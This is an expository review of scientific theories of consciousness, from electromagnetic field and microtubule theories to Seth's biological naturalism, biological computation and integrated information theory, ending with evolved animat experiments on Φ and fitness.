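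To test the two kinds of theory against each other, researchers would have to cancel the brain's electromagnetic field without changing how the neurons fire. If McFadden is right that the field helps to control firing, this may be impossible. His theory also has to explain why a person's consciousness has the boundary it does, since electromagnetic fields don't stop at the edge of the brain. Every electric circuit also produces these fields, so they aren't unique to living things.

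Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, gives large-scale electrical activity a more modest role. He thinks nervous systems are special because their neurons both send signals to particular targets through synapses and take part in diffuse patterns such as brain waves. These waves arise largely from ion movements too weak to cause spikes.

Some of his evidence comes from Bruno van Swinderen's experiments on fruit flies. When a shape moved past a fly, the fly's brain produced oscillations of 20 to 30 cycles per second. These changed when the researchers associated the shape with a reward, and they became much weaker in a sleep-like state. In a later experiment, flies saw two objects that flickered at different rates, so the researchers could tell from a fly's brain activity which object it was attending to. The flies usually preferred the larger object.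 But when the researchers stimulated a reward circuit to make the smaller one more attractive, the flies' own oscillations synchronised with its flicker.

Godfrey-Smith also sees a resemblance between these patterns and experience. At any moment, a person may be attending to a voice while feeling tired and vaguely aware of their posture, and all of this belongs to one overall state. If that state is a brain-wide pattern of activity, we would expect sights, sounds, posture and mood all to affect it at once. This resemblance suggests why the patterns might be related to experience, which a correlation alone would not do.

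The fly experiments are about attention, though, and attending to something may not require experiencing it. Ned Block also objects that electric lights and screens constantly expose us to flicker, which can affect the brain's oscillations. If the oscillations matter so much, why don't we notice more of an effect? Godfrey-Smith calls this a good question and leaves it open. Strobe lights flashing about ten times per second make many people see colours and geometric patterns that aren't there, which may be part of the answer. But the objection still applies to the many kinds of flicker that change brain activity without having this effect.

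Godfrey-Smith thinks a system could have the right patterns without being alive. He thinks an artificial brain could have them if engineers built diffuse, large-scale activity into its hardware, but that describing the patterns in software wouldn't be enough.

### Quantum effects in microtubules

The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff locate consciousness at a much smaller scale, in microtubules, the protein tubes that support a cell and serve as tracks for moving material inside it. They propose that the building blocks of these tubes can enter a superposition, a quantum combination of several states. They think that gravity eventually makes the superposition collapse into a single state, and that these collapses produce moments of experience.

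In 2024 Sana Khan, Michael Wiest and colleagues gave rats a drug that stabilises microtubules and then anaesthetised them with isoflurane. The rats took 69 seconds longer on average to lose the reflex that turns them upright, and losing it is a standard sign of unconsciousness in rodents. This suggests that isoflurane may work partly through microtubules. The result isn't evidence of quantum effects, because neurons need microtubules for ordinary transport, and a drug that changes them could affect signalling in several ways.

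The main physical objection is that the brain is too warm and wet for superpositions to last, because collisions with surrounding molecules destroy them. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that this would happen in microtubules within about 10⁻¹³ seconds. A single spike lasts about ten billion times longer. Hameroff and his colleagues replied that Tegmark had modelled the wrong kind of superposition and that conditions inside the cell might protect it. But nobody has observed a superposition in a living neuron that lasts as long as the theory requires. Liver cells, plants and the cerebellum also contain microtubules, so their presence alone can't explain why some tissue is conscious.

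### From bodily regulation to self-producing cells

Seth makes the most developed case that consciousness depends on being alive. He starts with predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts the signals it will receive and uses the errors to improve its predictions. In Seth's version, we experience the brain's best guess about what is causing those signals.

The brain also predicts signals from inside the body, but mainly to control the body's state. A prediction about blood pressure can act as a target. If the pressure is too low, the brain can reduce the error by raising the pressure instead of changing the prediction. Seth thinks this difference in purpose explains why vision presents us with objects in space, while emotions feel good or bad. On his view, vision helps us find out what is there, and emotions reflect how well the body is doing.

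Seth then argues that this regulation extends down to single cells. Living cells are *autopoietic*, meaning that they continually rebuild their own parts and the boundary that separates them from their surroundings. A computer, like a car factory, produces things but doesn't produce itself. Seth cites a 2023 study by Chintaluri and Vogels, which suggests that neurons produce some of their spikes to prevent a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds. If so, some of a neuron's signalling also helps to keep it alive.

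To connect cells with perception, Seth uses the free energy principle, a mathematical account of how living things persist. Suppose that a system has a model of the world, and that s is the signal it receives. Its variational free energy is

F = −log p(s) + D

where p(s) is the probability of the signal according to the model, and D is the distance between the system's current beliefs and the best beliefs it could form from that signal. The first term is large when the signal is surprising. D can't be negative, so F is always at least as large as the surprise, and a system can limit its surprise by keeping F low. For a living thing, the unsurprising states are supposed to be the ones it needs to stay in to survive, such as having a normal body temperature.

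Metabolism involves a quantity that physicists also call free energy. Seth suggests that the two kinds of free energy are in some physical sense the same, which would make perceiving and staying alive continuous with each other. He acknowledges that other researchers dispute this.

### Does Seth's argument reach consciousness?

Godfrey-Smith shares Seth's biological naturalism but doubts that prediction is the right basis for it. *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction* (Godfrey-Smith, 2025) describes a male funnel-web spider that can live safely in its den for years but has to leave and face an unpredictable world to mate. Staying in the den minimises surprise, but a male that never leaves has no offspring. Seth has answered similar examples by saying that organisms must let some things change to keep others the same. Godfrey-Smith replies that reproduction isn't a matter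 of keeping anything the same.

His other example is a coral that releases its eggs and sperm into the sea. The timing can be good or bad, but the coral never receives a signal indicating which. So it can't be choosing the time to make its future signals more predictable. These examples seem to refute the claim that all behaviour serves to reduce surprise, but they don't refute the narrower claim that brains perceive by making predictions. Seth could keep that narrower claim and his account of emotion, but he would then need another way to connect experience with the self-maintenance of cells.

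Reichert points out in *Is biology necessary for consciousness* that even if the free energy principle correctly describes both perception and metabolism, it doesn't follow that consciousness needs both. Reichert asks why it should matter to an animal's experience that its cells regenerate. The question is harder for Seth because he doesn't think that all living things are conscious. Seth suggests that consciousness may also require bringing together many signals from the body and the world in the service of survival. But that added requirement may then provide most of the explanation, and perhaps a robot could meet it.

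Some philosophers accept the stronger conclusion that self-production implies consciousness, a view that *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) attributes to Evan Thompson. This would leave no gap between life and experience, but it would also mean that bacteria are conscious. It also raises the question of why a person's experience disappears in dreamless sleep, when every cell in the brain is still producing itself.

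Seth uses other examples to argue that a brain's functions are hard to separate from its material. One, from Rosa Cao, is nitric oxide, a gas that neurons use as a signal. Most chemical messengers act on receptors at particular places, but nitric oxide passes freely through membranes and can affect any cell nearby. Silicon replacements for neurons would have to detect it at an enormous number of locations, which Seth considers infeasible.

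This strengthens Cao's objection to the replacement argument, but it is only a weak reason to think that chips can't be conscious. Engineers designing an artificial brain from scratch wouldn't need to use a gas, and a simulation could calculate how the signal spreads. If some spikes protect the neuron that produces them, a chip could send the same spikes without needing the protection. Whether anything important would be missing depends on whether experience requires the chemistry itself. *Can artificial systems become conscious* makes the same point about simulated metabolism.

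Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to life. Engineers already use predictive processing in AI, build chips that run in continuous time, and make robots with bodies. Self-maintenance might be useful in machines too. Kleiner thinks this leaves biological naturalists with a dilemma. If they say consciousness depends on one of these properties, they may soon have to call some machines conscious, or even alive. If they keep switching to whichever property machines still lack, their theory rests only on the current gaps between machines and living things.

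Seth can accept part of this, because he already allows that life needn't be based on carbon and that machines become better candidates for consciousness as they become more lifelike. The dilemma is more serious for anyone who thinks that no artificial system could be conscious.

Kleiner suggests a definition that avoids both options. Functionalists think that all systems capable of feeling pain share some organisation, which we could in principle describe mathematically. Kleiner would define biological naturalism as the claim that no such description exists. If building a machine requires a formal description of it, then a machine's design could never make it conscious. This definition doesn't mention life or any property that engineers might copy. But it is purely negative, and it is hard to see what evidence could establish that no description would work.

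### Computation that depends on its material

The neuroscientists Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru take a position between Seth's and the functionalists'. They accept that the brain computes, but not that it computes in the way a digital computer does. Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026) gives Milinkovic's summary of the three features that set biological computation apart:

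- **It is hybrid.** Spikes are discrete events, but voltages and chemical concentrations vary continuously, and each affects the other.
- **It can't be separated by scale.** A programmer can ignore a computer's transistors. In a brain, a change to the channels in a cell's membrane can change what the whole circuit computes.
- **Energy limits shape it.** The brain has a tight energy budget, which affects what it can represent and how it learns.

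The energy limit may explain why the scales are hard to separate. Seth describes an argument based on what the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton calls mortal computation. For a program to run identically on any machine, each machine has to spend energy correcting errors so that every 1 remains a 1. A brain saves that energy if its computations use the peculiarities of its own cells, but then nobody can copy the computation to different hardware, and it disappears when the brain dies.

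Scale-inseparability sounds vague, but researchers can make it precise. Let X be a detailed description of a system and Y a summary of it, such as the average firing rate in each region. The summary is *informationally closed* if

I(Yₜ₊₁ ; Xₜ | Yₜ) = 0

which means that once you know the current summary, the details tell you nothing more about the next one. Engineers design computers so that this is true of their logical states. Seth thinks that it may be partly or wholly false of brains, and that measurements could show how far we can ignore the finer details.

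Milinkovic and Aru don't claim that only living things compute in this way, and some electronic circuits already share one of the features. In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson used a process modelled on evolution to configure electronic chips. Some of the resulting circuits relied on how close their components were to the chip's power supply, and others worked only at certain room temperatures. Their function depended on physical details that a circuit diagram would leave out. Some brain-inspired chips also combine spikes with continuous signals.

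The link with consciousness is weaker. Dror, Bergerbest and Salti (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness*, note that Milinkovic and Aru appeal to features of experience such as its unity and coherence over time. Dror and colleagues object that this doesn't yet show that consciousness *consists* in such computation, which may just be how brains happen to achieve it. The cerebellum is another problem, because its neurons also mix spikes with continuous voltages under similar energy limits, yet it seems to contribute little to consciousness.

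Continuous signals might matter because a digital computer has to round them off, and in a chaotic system even a tiny rounding error soon leads to a completely different outcome. Klatzmann and Doerig reply that a computer can't predict the weather on a particular day next year, but it can reproduce the typical behaviour of the atmosphere, including how hurricanes form. Perhaps a digital brain would likewise have different thoughts from the original but the same kind of mental life.

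Chalmers gives a related reply, that neurons are somewhat random, so a duplicate only has to do something the original might have done. Godfrey-Smith objects that neurons change every time they are used, so small differences between the duplicate and the original can build up. That seems right, but every chance event also makes people's brains diverge from what they might have been, and nobody thinks this threatens their consciousness.

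In 2026, Dean Buonomano gave a different reason for thinking that continuity matters. According to Dror and colleagues, he argues that experience flows in real time, whereas a digital computer works in separate steps and can pause without affecting the result. But a process may not need to be continuous to produce an experience of flow. A film looks continuous although it consists of still frames. The comparison is imperfect because the viewer's brain runs continuously, but it shows that we can't simply infer the properties of a process from the experience.

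### The debate in 2026

Much of the recent argument is about whether computation is something a machine really does or only a way of describing the machine. Alexander Lerchner calls it an "abstraction fallacy" to treat a computational description as the physical process itself. He argues that someone has to decide which voltages count as 0 and which as 1, so computation depends on an interpreter, while consciousness doesn't. In his view, adding sensors and limbs wouldn't make a machine conscious, because its program would still only manipulate numbers. In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) trace similar arguments back several decades and conclude that consciousness depends on physical processes grounded in metabolism.

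Their opponents reply that some computational descriptions are better than others because they match real causes inside the machine. Bishop and Nasuto accept that this rules out many descriptions, but think an observer still has to choose where the system ends and which of its states to count. This seriously challenges the claim that a program is enough for consciousness, but gives much less support to the claim about metabolism. A silicon chip is also a physical system with its own causes and effects, whatever we say it computes, and Lerchner himself thinks a non-biological system could be conscious if it had the right physical dynamics. Klatzmann and Doerig point out that computational functionalism and biological naturalism could both be false.

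Others have tried to describe the disagreement in terms that both sides could accept. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) treats it as an empirical question whether living tissue has features that no other material can reproduce, and recommends judging analogue and brain-like hardware separately from ordinary computers. Chandaria and colleagues, including Seth, treat a theory's material requirements as limits on which systems can carry out the functions that matter in that theory. For example, someone who thinks that consciousness needs continuous electrical activity would reject today's digital chips but might accept another kind.

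Progress will probably depend on the kind of predictions that Klatzmann and Doerig ask for, and Milinkovic and Aru's theory could provide one. If consciousness requires computation that can't be separated by scale, the fine details of neural activity might matter more to the behaviour of the whole cortex during waking and dreaming than during dreamless sleep. Researchers could look for this difference with the measures of closure that Seth describes. If they didn't find it, living neurons might still compute in an unusual way, but there would be less reason to think that this makes us conscious.

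## Which wiring patterns give the most integrated information?

If consciousness depends on how neurons connect, some patterns of connections should suit it better than others. IIT offers the most detailed account of which ones, because it gives every network a number, Φ, that depends only on how the network's parts affect one another. But Tononi and his colleagues have redefined Φ several times since 2004, and the patterns with the highest Φ have changed too. The early optimised networks were irregular, but the pattern now favoured is a regular grid.

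### Effective information and the weakest split

A digital camera with a million light sensors, each on or off, has 2^1,000,000 possible states. But the sensors don't affect one another, so cutting the chip into a million pieces wouldn't change what any sensor does. Tononi used this example to show why having many states isn't enough for consciousness. His 2004 measure counts only the information that one part of a system passes to another.

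To calculate it, divide a set of elements into two parts, A and B. Set A's outputs at random, with every combination equally likely, and find out how much B's response depends on them. The result is the *effective information* from A to B:

EI(A→B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(A, B)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. H(A, B) is the entropy of the two parts together, and it is lower than H(A) + H(B) if B's response depends on A. Since A's outputs are random, any dependence must come from A's effect on B. Repeating the procedure from B to A and adding the two results gives the effective information for that split.

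Φ is the effective information across the set's weakest split. A single element can't exchange much information with anything, so the split with the lowest effective information would often be one that separates a single element from the rest. To correct for this, Tononi divides the effective information for each split by the maximum entropy of the smaller part, and picks the split with the lowest result. Φ is the effective information for that split before the division.

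In the 2004 theory, a set counts as a complex, and so as one conscious entity, if its Φ is above zero and it isn't part of a larger set with a higher Φ.

### Pairs and rings

In a simple example, two units are each either 0 or 1, and both update once, at the same moment, by copying the other's previous value. If we set the first at random, the second matches it one step later, which gives 1 bit of effective information. The other direction adds another bit. There is only one way to split a pair, so Φ is 2 bits.

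Two such pairs with no connections between them have 16 possible states together, but neither pair affects the other, so Φ for the whole is 0. Each pair is a separate complex with a Φ of 2 bits.

Suppose instead that the units form a ring, and each copies the unit before it. Cutting the ring into two arcs breaks one connection in each direction, so the effective information is 2 bits wherever we cut. In a ring of ten units, separating one unit from the rest gives a corrected value of 2/1 = 2, while cutting the ring into two groups of five gives 2/5 = 0.4. The weakest split is therefore into halves, and Φ is 2 bits, as it would be for a ring of a million units.

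So loops aren't enough for a high Φ. Every unit in the ring eventually affects every other, but the two halves never exchange more than one bit each way per step. To do better, a network needs many connections across every balanced split, and those connections have to carry different information. Even then, neither part can pass the other more information than the smaller part can hold, so a network of n binary units can't have a Φ above n bits.

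### Networks optimised for Φ

Tononi's best-known simulated network had eight elements. The simulation started with random connection strengths and adjusted them to increase Φ, which reached 74 bits. Each element stood for a small group of neurons and could take a continuous range of values, so Φ could exceed the 8-bit maximum for eight binary units. The number of bits also depends on how much noise the model includes, so the 74 bits can only be meaningfully compared with results for other networks in the same model.

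In the optimised network, each element had a different pattern of connections and could reach every other element, directly or through intermediaries. When Tononi spread the same amount of connectivity evenly, so that all the elements were wired alike, Φ fell to 20 bits. When he used it to form four separate modules, each module became a separate complex with a Φ of 20 bits.

Tononi's model of the cerebellum had 24 elements in three modules of eight, with strong connections within each module and little interaction between them. Each module formed its own complex, again with a Φ of 20 bits. He concluded that a strongly modular structure must have low Φ however many elements it contains.

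The model supports only part of this conclusion. Each cerebellar module had as many elements as the network that reached 74 bits, so the wiring inside the module, rather than its isolation, must have kept its Φ at 20 bits. Isolation does stop Φ from growing as more modules join the network, an important limit in a structure as large as the cerebellum. But a cerebellum with better wiring inside its modules could contain many complexes with a much higher Φ.

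Olaf Sporns, Tononi and Edelman had already searched, in *Theoretical neuroanatomy* (2000), for wiring that scored highly on a measure closer to their earlier dynamical complexity than to Φ. The highest-scoring networks had densely connected groups of units, with sparser two-way connections between the groups. Known connections between areas of the macaque visual cortex and the cat cortex followed a similar pattern. This comparison is closer to evidence about real brains than the 2004 simulations are, because the cortical wiring came from anatomical data. However, the measure describes statistical relations in a network's activity, while Φ is meant to capture how the parts affect one another.

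Balduzzi and Tononi (2008), in *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems*, imagined four binary elements that run through all 16 of their possible states in order, like a binary counter. If the elements drive one another, integrated information is 4 bits in some states and 0.19 bits in others. If each element just replays its own list of values, integrated information is always zero, even though the activity is the same.

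In their version, information depends on how far a network's current state narrows down its previous one. If only one of the eight possible states of a three-unit network could have led to the current state, the network generates 3 bits. Integrated information is the amount left over once the parts, considered separately, have done as much of this narrowing as they can. The results for different kinds of wiring were broadly similar to those from 2004:

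| Wiring | Tononi (2004), continuous elements | Balduzzi and Tononi (2008), binary elements |
|---|---|---|
| Varied, optimised | 74 bits (8 elements) | 3.75 bits (8 elements) |
| The same for every element | 20 bits (8 elements) | At most 1 bit on average, whatever the size |
| Modular | 20 bits per module | 1.2 bits per four-element module, 0.7 for the whole |
| Square grid | Not tested | At most 2.3 bits (9 elements of the same type as the optimised network) |
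| One-way | 10 bits (chain of 4 elements) | 0.3 to 1 bit, depending on the state (branching tree) |

The grid integrated less information than the optimised network, despite having one more element. A grid with n units along each side has n² units, but only about n connections cross its middle. Balduzzi and Tononi therefore called grids an inefficient way to integrate information, and suggested that some long-range connections could help. Cortical neurons have many connections to their neighbours and some to distant areas, which fits that suggestion.

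They also found that the same wiring can score very differently from moment to moment. In networks whose elements fire when they receive at least two spikes, integrated information was highest when an intermediate number of elements were firing, and low when nearly all were silent or nearly all were active. A network that is optimal on this measure is therefore optimal only in certain states.

All these networks are tiny, because the calculations quickly become impossible as units are added. In *Optimizing Integrated Information with a Prior Guided Random Search Algorithm*, Garrido-Merchán and Sánchez-Cañizares (2022) searched for networks with high Φ, as defined in the theory's 2014 version. The computing time grows roughly as n × 53ⁿ, so each extra unit multiplies it by more than 50, and they stopped at five units. Their highest reported Φ was 3.17, from a search that learned which network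 sizes were most promising, compared with 2.08 from an ordinary random search.

Larger networks had a higher Φ on average. In one comparison, the mean was 0.14 for networks of four units and 0.33 for networks of five. The gap between these averages and the best result suggests that high Φ is rare among random networks. But the search ranked tables of transitions between states rather than types of wiring, so it provides little evidence about which connections produced the high values.

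### What IIT 4.0 changed

The current version of the theory, set out in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023), uses two quantities where the 2004 version used only Φ. It uses *system integrated information*, φₛ, to find the complexes, and *structure integrated information*, Φ, to measure the quantity of consciousness of each complex.

To calculate φₛ, take the system's current state and find the next state that it specifies most strongly. Then replace some of the connections with noise and see how much less likely that next state becomes:

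φₑ = p × log₂(p / p′)

Here p is the probability of the next state with the system intact, and p′ is its probability after the cut. If the cut makes the state more likely, φₑ counts as zero. In the pair of units that copy each other, the next state is certain. Cutting both connections makes all four possible next states equally likely, so φₑ for that cut is 1 × log₂(1 / ¼) = 2. A similar formula gives a value for the state's likely cause, and φₛ is the smaller of the two values at the weakest cut.

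Some of these changes affect which wiring patterns score well. In 2004, information flowing one way was enough for a positive Φ, which is why the chain of four elements reached 10 bits. A cut can now remove connections in one direction only, so φₛ is zero for the chain and for any other system with a part that can't affect the rest or can't be affected by it. Complexes could also overlap in 2004, but now the set with the highest φₛ excludes every set that shares a unit with it. Because φₛ includes the factor p, noisy connections lower a system's score more than before.

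The new Φ is the sum of the integrated information of a complex's *distinctions* and *relations*. Any subset of the complex's units can contribute a distinction if it has a cause and an effect within the complex that its parts don't fully account for. A relation exists where the causes or effects of distinctions overlap on the same units in the same states. According to IIT, the distinctions and relations also determine what the experience is like.

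### Why Φ can grow so fast

A complex of N units has 2^N − 1 subsets that might each contribute a distinction, and any combination of distinctions might form a relation. The number of possible relations is therefore 2^(2^N − 1) − 1.

| Units in the complex | Possible distinctions | Possible relations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 127 |
| 4 | 15 | 32,767 |
| 5 | 31 | About 2.1 billion |
| 10 | 1,023 | About 9 × 10³⁰⁷ |

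In *Upper bounds for integrated information*, Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2024) proved that the integrated information of one distinction can't exceed the number of possible connections between the units that specify it and the units they affect. The same limit applies to causes. Adding this limit over all subsets of the system's N units gives a total of at most (N²/2) × 2^N for the distinctions. The total for the relations grows no faster than about N² × 2^(2^N).

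No network with more than one unit can reach the first of these limits, because overlapping subsets cannot all reach their maximum scores at once. For example, if every unit completely determines its own next state, each scores as high as a single unit can, but larger subsets contribute nothing because they have no effect beyond those of their members. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi constructed networks that balance the scores of overlapping subsets, and the totals for the distinctions in these networks grew at a rate close to 2^N. They found that in networks of 12 units, subsets of seven could contribute the most in total. Larger subsets could each score higher, but there were fewer of them.

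The relations contribute far more to the total. Adding one unit to a complex roughly squares the number of possible relations, so the number of units can affect Φ more than almost anything else about the complex. If a brain's main complex left out even a few units that it could have included, its Φ might be a minute fraction of the maximum. A brain could therefore be extremely well suited to consciousness by any ordinary standard and still be far from optimal on this measure.

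### The case for the posterior cortex

By Zaeemzadeh and Tononi's calculations, regular wiring can give more integrated information than random wiring. The relations can add up to a higher total when distinctions that involve equally many units also have equal integrated information. A grid might meet this condition because so many of its subsets have the same pattern of connections, but random wiring can't. The total also rises when each distinction's causes and effects cover many units, which favours dense connections. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi conjecture that the densely connected grids at the back and centre of the cortex form an enormous complex, with a far higher Φ than any complex in the cerebellum or much of the prefrontal cortex.

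This doesn't contradict the earlier finding that grids are inefficient, because the two results concern different quantities. Balduzzi and Tononi measured how much information crosses a network's weakest split, and a grid scores low on that for its size. In IIT 4.0, a large grid's φₛ only has to be higher than that of every overlapping set. If it is, Φ depends on the grid's distinctions and relations, and a large grid can have a vast number of them.

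In *Integrated Information Theory: A Consciousness-First Approach to What Exists*, Tononi and Boly (2026) expect the back of the cortex to form one large complex because of its wiring. Neighbouring neurons there connect in a grid, and further connections spread out and converge between successive levels of sensory processing. This should leave few "fault lines", where weak or one-way connections would make the network easy to divide. Many prefrontal areas seem to have modular local wiring, so Tononi and Boly expect the main complex to exclude them, even if those areas have as many connections as the ones at the back. They acknowledge that this prediction is controversial.

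The mathematical results give the conjecture only limited support. An upper bound is a limit on the integrated information of any network of a given size, so it is the same for a grid as for a cerebellum of that size. The huge difference between them comes from assuming that one forms a single large complex and the other doesn't. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi didn't calculate φₛ for a realistic piece of either. Their best networks are also optimal in only one state, and a brain has to pass through many states every second. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi leave open whether a network can do as well in several states.

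### Does the theory explain the cerebellum?

IIT's explanation of the cerebellum's small role in consciousness depends on the cerebellum's modules being nearly independent. McFadden objects that the cerebellum has too many connections with the cortex for this to be true. The 2004 model doesn't address this objection because the model doesn't include the cortex.

Tononi and Boly offer a possible answer. They argue that a one-way loop that leaves the main complex and returns to it can strongly influence the complex without joining it, because the loop is easy to cut. As in the ring of copying units, removing a loop of any length breaks only two connections, where it leaves the complex and where it returns. But the brain has many such loops side by side, and the effect of cutting them all off depends on how many there are and how much they interact. McFadden's objection doesn't refute IIT, but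 supporters would need to calculate this effect before claiming that the theory explains the cerebellum.

The Φ of the cerebellum's modules also depends on their size. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi say that small complexes must have very low Φ, but a complex of just 20 units could have up to about 10^315,000 relations, which is small only compared with the number in a larger complex. A module must be tiny or poorly wired internally for its Φ to be low in the ordinary sense. Tononi and Boly say that the cerebellum's zones are feed-forward, which would keep φₛ at zero if it were strictly true. But the cerebellum has inhibitory feedback, so φₛ depends on how strong its loops are.

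Cerullo (2015) objects in *The Problem with Phi* that even if IIT is right about the cerebellum, so is a theory that nobody has any reason to believe. He invents one, Circular Coordinated Message Theory, in which consciousness is the circulation of information in loops. The theory's measure of consciousness, Omicron, is the circulation in the whole system minus what remains after the system is divided at its weakest point. The cerebellum has a low Omicron because its modules have few connections with one another. Cutting the fibres between the hemispheres leaves two systems with a high Omicron, so the invented theory also matches Tononi's view of split-brain patients.

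A defender of IIT could answer that Omicron borrows the theory's central idea of comparing a whole with its parts, so the two should be expected to agree. Cerullo also doesn't give a formula precise enough to calculate Omicron for even a small network. But these objections don't refute his main point, since recurrent processing theory and GNWT also account for the cerebellum without Φ. He also suggests a simpler explanation, that the cerebellum mainly helps coordinate planned movements, while consciousness is tied to functions such as attention.

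Cerullo also questions the original motivation for Φ. Tononi says your experience of a dark room is informative because it rules out an immense number of other experiences, such as seeing any frame of any film. Cerullo agrees that brains can distinguish a huge number of states, but he doesn't share the intuition that ruling out alternatives produces experience. Introspection probably can't settle this, since someone looking at a dark room doesn't notice the alternatives being excluded.

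### Does a brain have a value of Φ?

Computing Φ for a brain is impossible in practice, and Barrett and colleagues argue that the current formulas don't even define a value of Φ for a brain.

The formulas require the probability of each possible next state given only the present state. A system is Markovian if its present state is enough to determine these probabilities. The toy networks are Markovian by design, but brains, as neuroscientists usually describe them, are not. If we describe each neuron only as spiking or silent, two brains could be in the same present state and still differ in what they are likely to do next, because a neuron that spiked a few milliseconds ago is less likely to spike than one that has been silent for longer. One could treat all histories as equally likely, but Barrett and colleagues point out that the answer doesn't always converge as more of the past is included.

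A better description might remove this memory, but IIT doesn't let researchers choose a description for convenience. They have to compare every way of dividing the system into units, every time step and every definition of the units' states, and use the combination that maximises integrated information. Barrett and colleagues argue that this procedure fails if even one of these descriptions has memory.

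The choice of units can change the result completely. Balduzzi and Tononi describe a component with 2ⁿ possible outputs that copies another one like it, which seems to give n bits of integrated information. But if each component consists of n binary elements, and each element copies its counterpart, the system is n separate pairs and has no integrated information as a whole. The 2004 simulations treated a group of neurons as one element, so their relevance to the brain depends on whether such groups act as single units.

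The formulas also start by treating all possible states as equally likely. This makes sense for a unit with two states, but not for a quantity such as a membrane's voltage, which varies continuously and has no exact limits.

Tononi and Boly's overview suggests a reply to both difficulties. They assume that the physical world is ultimately made of a finite number of smallest units that change in discrete steps. At that level, there would be no continuous quantities, and a complete description of the present might leave no hidden memory. Their theory also allows larger units whose states cover several time steps, so a neuron's recent spikes could count as part of its present state.

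This makes it more plausible that Φ could have a definite value, but it relies on an assumption about physics that may be false. Barrett and colleagues note that the most successful fundamental theories describe continuous fields, and they recommend rewriting IIT in those terms. Also, no one has shown that larger units remove the memory from every description that has to be compared. Until someone does, "the Φ of this brain" is not a defined quantity, though a completed theory might define it.

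Zaeemzadeh and Tononi accept that exact calculations are unrealistic for large systems. They compare IIT with statistical physics and quantum mechanics, where researchers also rely on approximations, and present their bounds as a step towards approximating IIT's quantities. Barrett and colleagues reply that an approximation needs a well-defined target and a known limit on the error. Newton's theory of gravity approximates Einstein's in this sense, because physicists can say how far off a rocket's calculated path might be. By contrast, a country's economic output is only a proxy for its standard of living, because no formula connects the two.

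The integration measures researchers have applied to brain data are proxies in this sense. In simple models, changing one setting often raises some proxies for Φ and lowers others, so a brain could look more integrated on one proxy and less on another. There is less disagreement about PCI, which Tononi and Boly themselves call a "crude proxy".

Some of IIT's claims about wiring don't depend on calculating Φ. In a simple grid, a connected patch of units can't be divided without cutting a connection. These patches overlap and contain one another just as regions of our visual field do, and IIT's supporters use this to explain why space feels extended. Barrett and colleagues count this explanation among the theory's achievements, and Cerullo's invented theory has no comparable explanation.

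The explanation also leads to the unusual prediction that changing the connections in the grid should change how space looks, even if the neurons' activity stays the same. In an initial test, researchers repeatedly flashed two nearby spots together to strengthen the connections between the corresponding places in the visual cortex. Participants then saw the space between two other, more distant spots as contracted. However, Tononi and Boly only presume that the more distant spots caused the same activity as before, which the prediction requires. Researchers are now testing for a similar contraction in people with a blind area near the centre of their vision caused by damage to the primary visual cortex.

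## Do evolution and learning favour integrated networks?

High Φ seems to be rare among random networks, so if brains are highly integrated, something must have made them so. Researchers can't measure Φ in extinct animals, but they can simulate the evolution of networks small enough to calculate Φ for, and track how it changes over thousands of generations.

### Animats in mazes

An animat is a simulated agent that senses a simple world and moves around in it. Its brain is a network of a few binary units, and its genome is a string of numbers that determines how each unit's next state depends on the others. A program scores the animats on a task, copies the genomes of higher scorers more often, and adds random mutations. An animat's wiring doesn't change during its life, so all improvement comes from selection.

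In *Integrated Information Increases with Fitness in the Evolution of Animats*, Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues (2011) evolved animats to cross a maze of parallel walls, each with one door. The animats had six sensors, four internal units and two units that controlled movement. While an animat stood in a doorway, one sensor showed whether the next door was to the right. This signal disappeared when the animat moved on, so the animat had to store the direction until it reached the next wall.

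The team ran 64 separate evolutions, each with 300 animats and 50,000 generations. They then compared the runs' final fitness with Φ, using a measure close to the 2008 version, averaged over the network's states. The rank correlation was 0.94, where 1 would mean that fitness and Φ put the runs in the same order. Fitness correlated less strongly with the information that the sensors carried about the next movement (0.63) and with the information that the whole network's state carried about its next state (0.34).

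Even the fittest animats weren't very integrated. Φ was almost always below 2 bits, and the most integrated set of units was usually much smaller than the whole network. Edlund and colleagues say that it isn't easy to evolve working networks with high Φ.

Joshi, Tononi and Koch (2013), in *The Minimal Complexity of Adapting Agents Increases with Fitness*, repeated the experiment with 126 runs and found a looser relationship. The correlation was 0.79 across runs and averaged 0.69 within single runs, where it varied widely. The relationship was looser because fitter animats had a higher minimum Φ but no apparent maximum, so animats that were equally good at the task could differ a lot in integration. A nearly optimal animat that the researchers designed by hand had a Φ of 1.68 bits, just above the minimum for its fitness.

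Joshi and colleagues also tested what happens without selection by choosing parents at random after the first 45,000 generations. Within 1,000 more generations, the highest fitness fell from 91% to 0.03%, and Φ fell from as much as 1.57 bits to 0.12. So selection was maintaining the integration, but this doesn't show that integration made the animats successful, because unchecked mutations would have destroyed any other complex feature of their brains too.

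### Catching and avoiding blocks

Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats*, tested whether integration depends on how much memory a task needs. Their animats had two sensors, four internal units and two motor units. Blocks fell diagonally, one at a time, and the animat had to catch some sizes and avoid others. The sensors had a gap between them, so only blocks at least three units wide could activate both at once.

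The team ran each of the four tasks 50 times, for 60,000 generations per run. The first generation had no connections between units. The team used the 2014 version of Φ, which is zero unless there is feedback between different units. A unit that feeds back onto itself can store information, but this doesn't count as integration because a single unit can't be divided.

| Block sizes | Average final score | Average correlation between Φ and fitness within a run | How well animats did with Φ = 0 |
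|---|---|---|---|
| Catch 1, avoid 3 | 94% | 0.11 | 7 of the 13 perfect animats had Φ = 0 |
| Catch 1, avoid 2 | 94% | 0.21 | 6 of the 22 perfect animats had Φ = 0 |
| Catch 1 and 4, avoid 2 and 3 | 83% | 0.27 | The best scored 96.1% |
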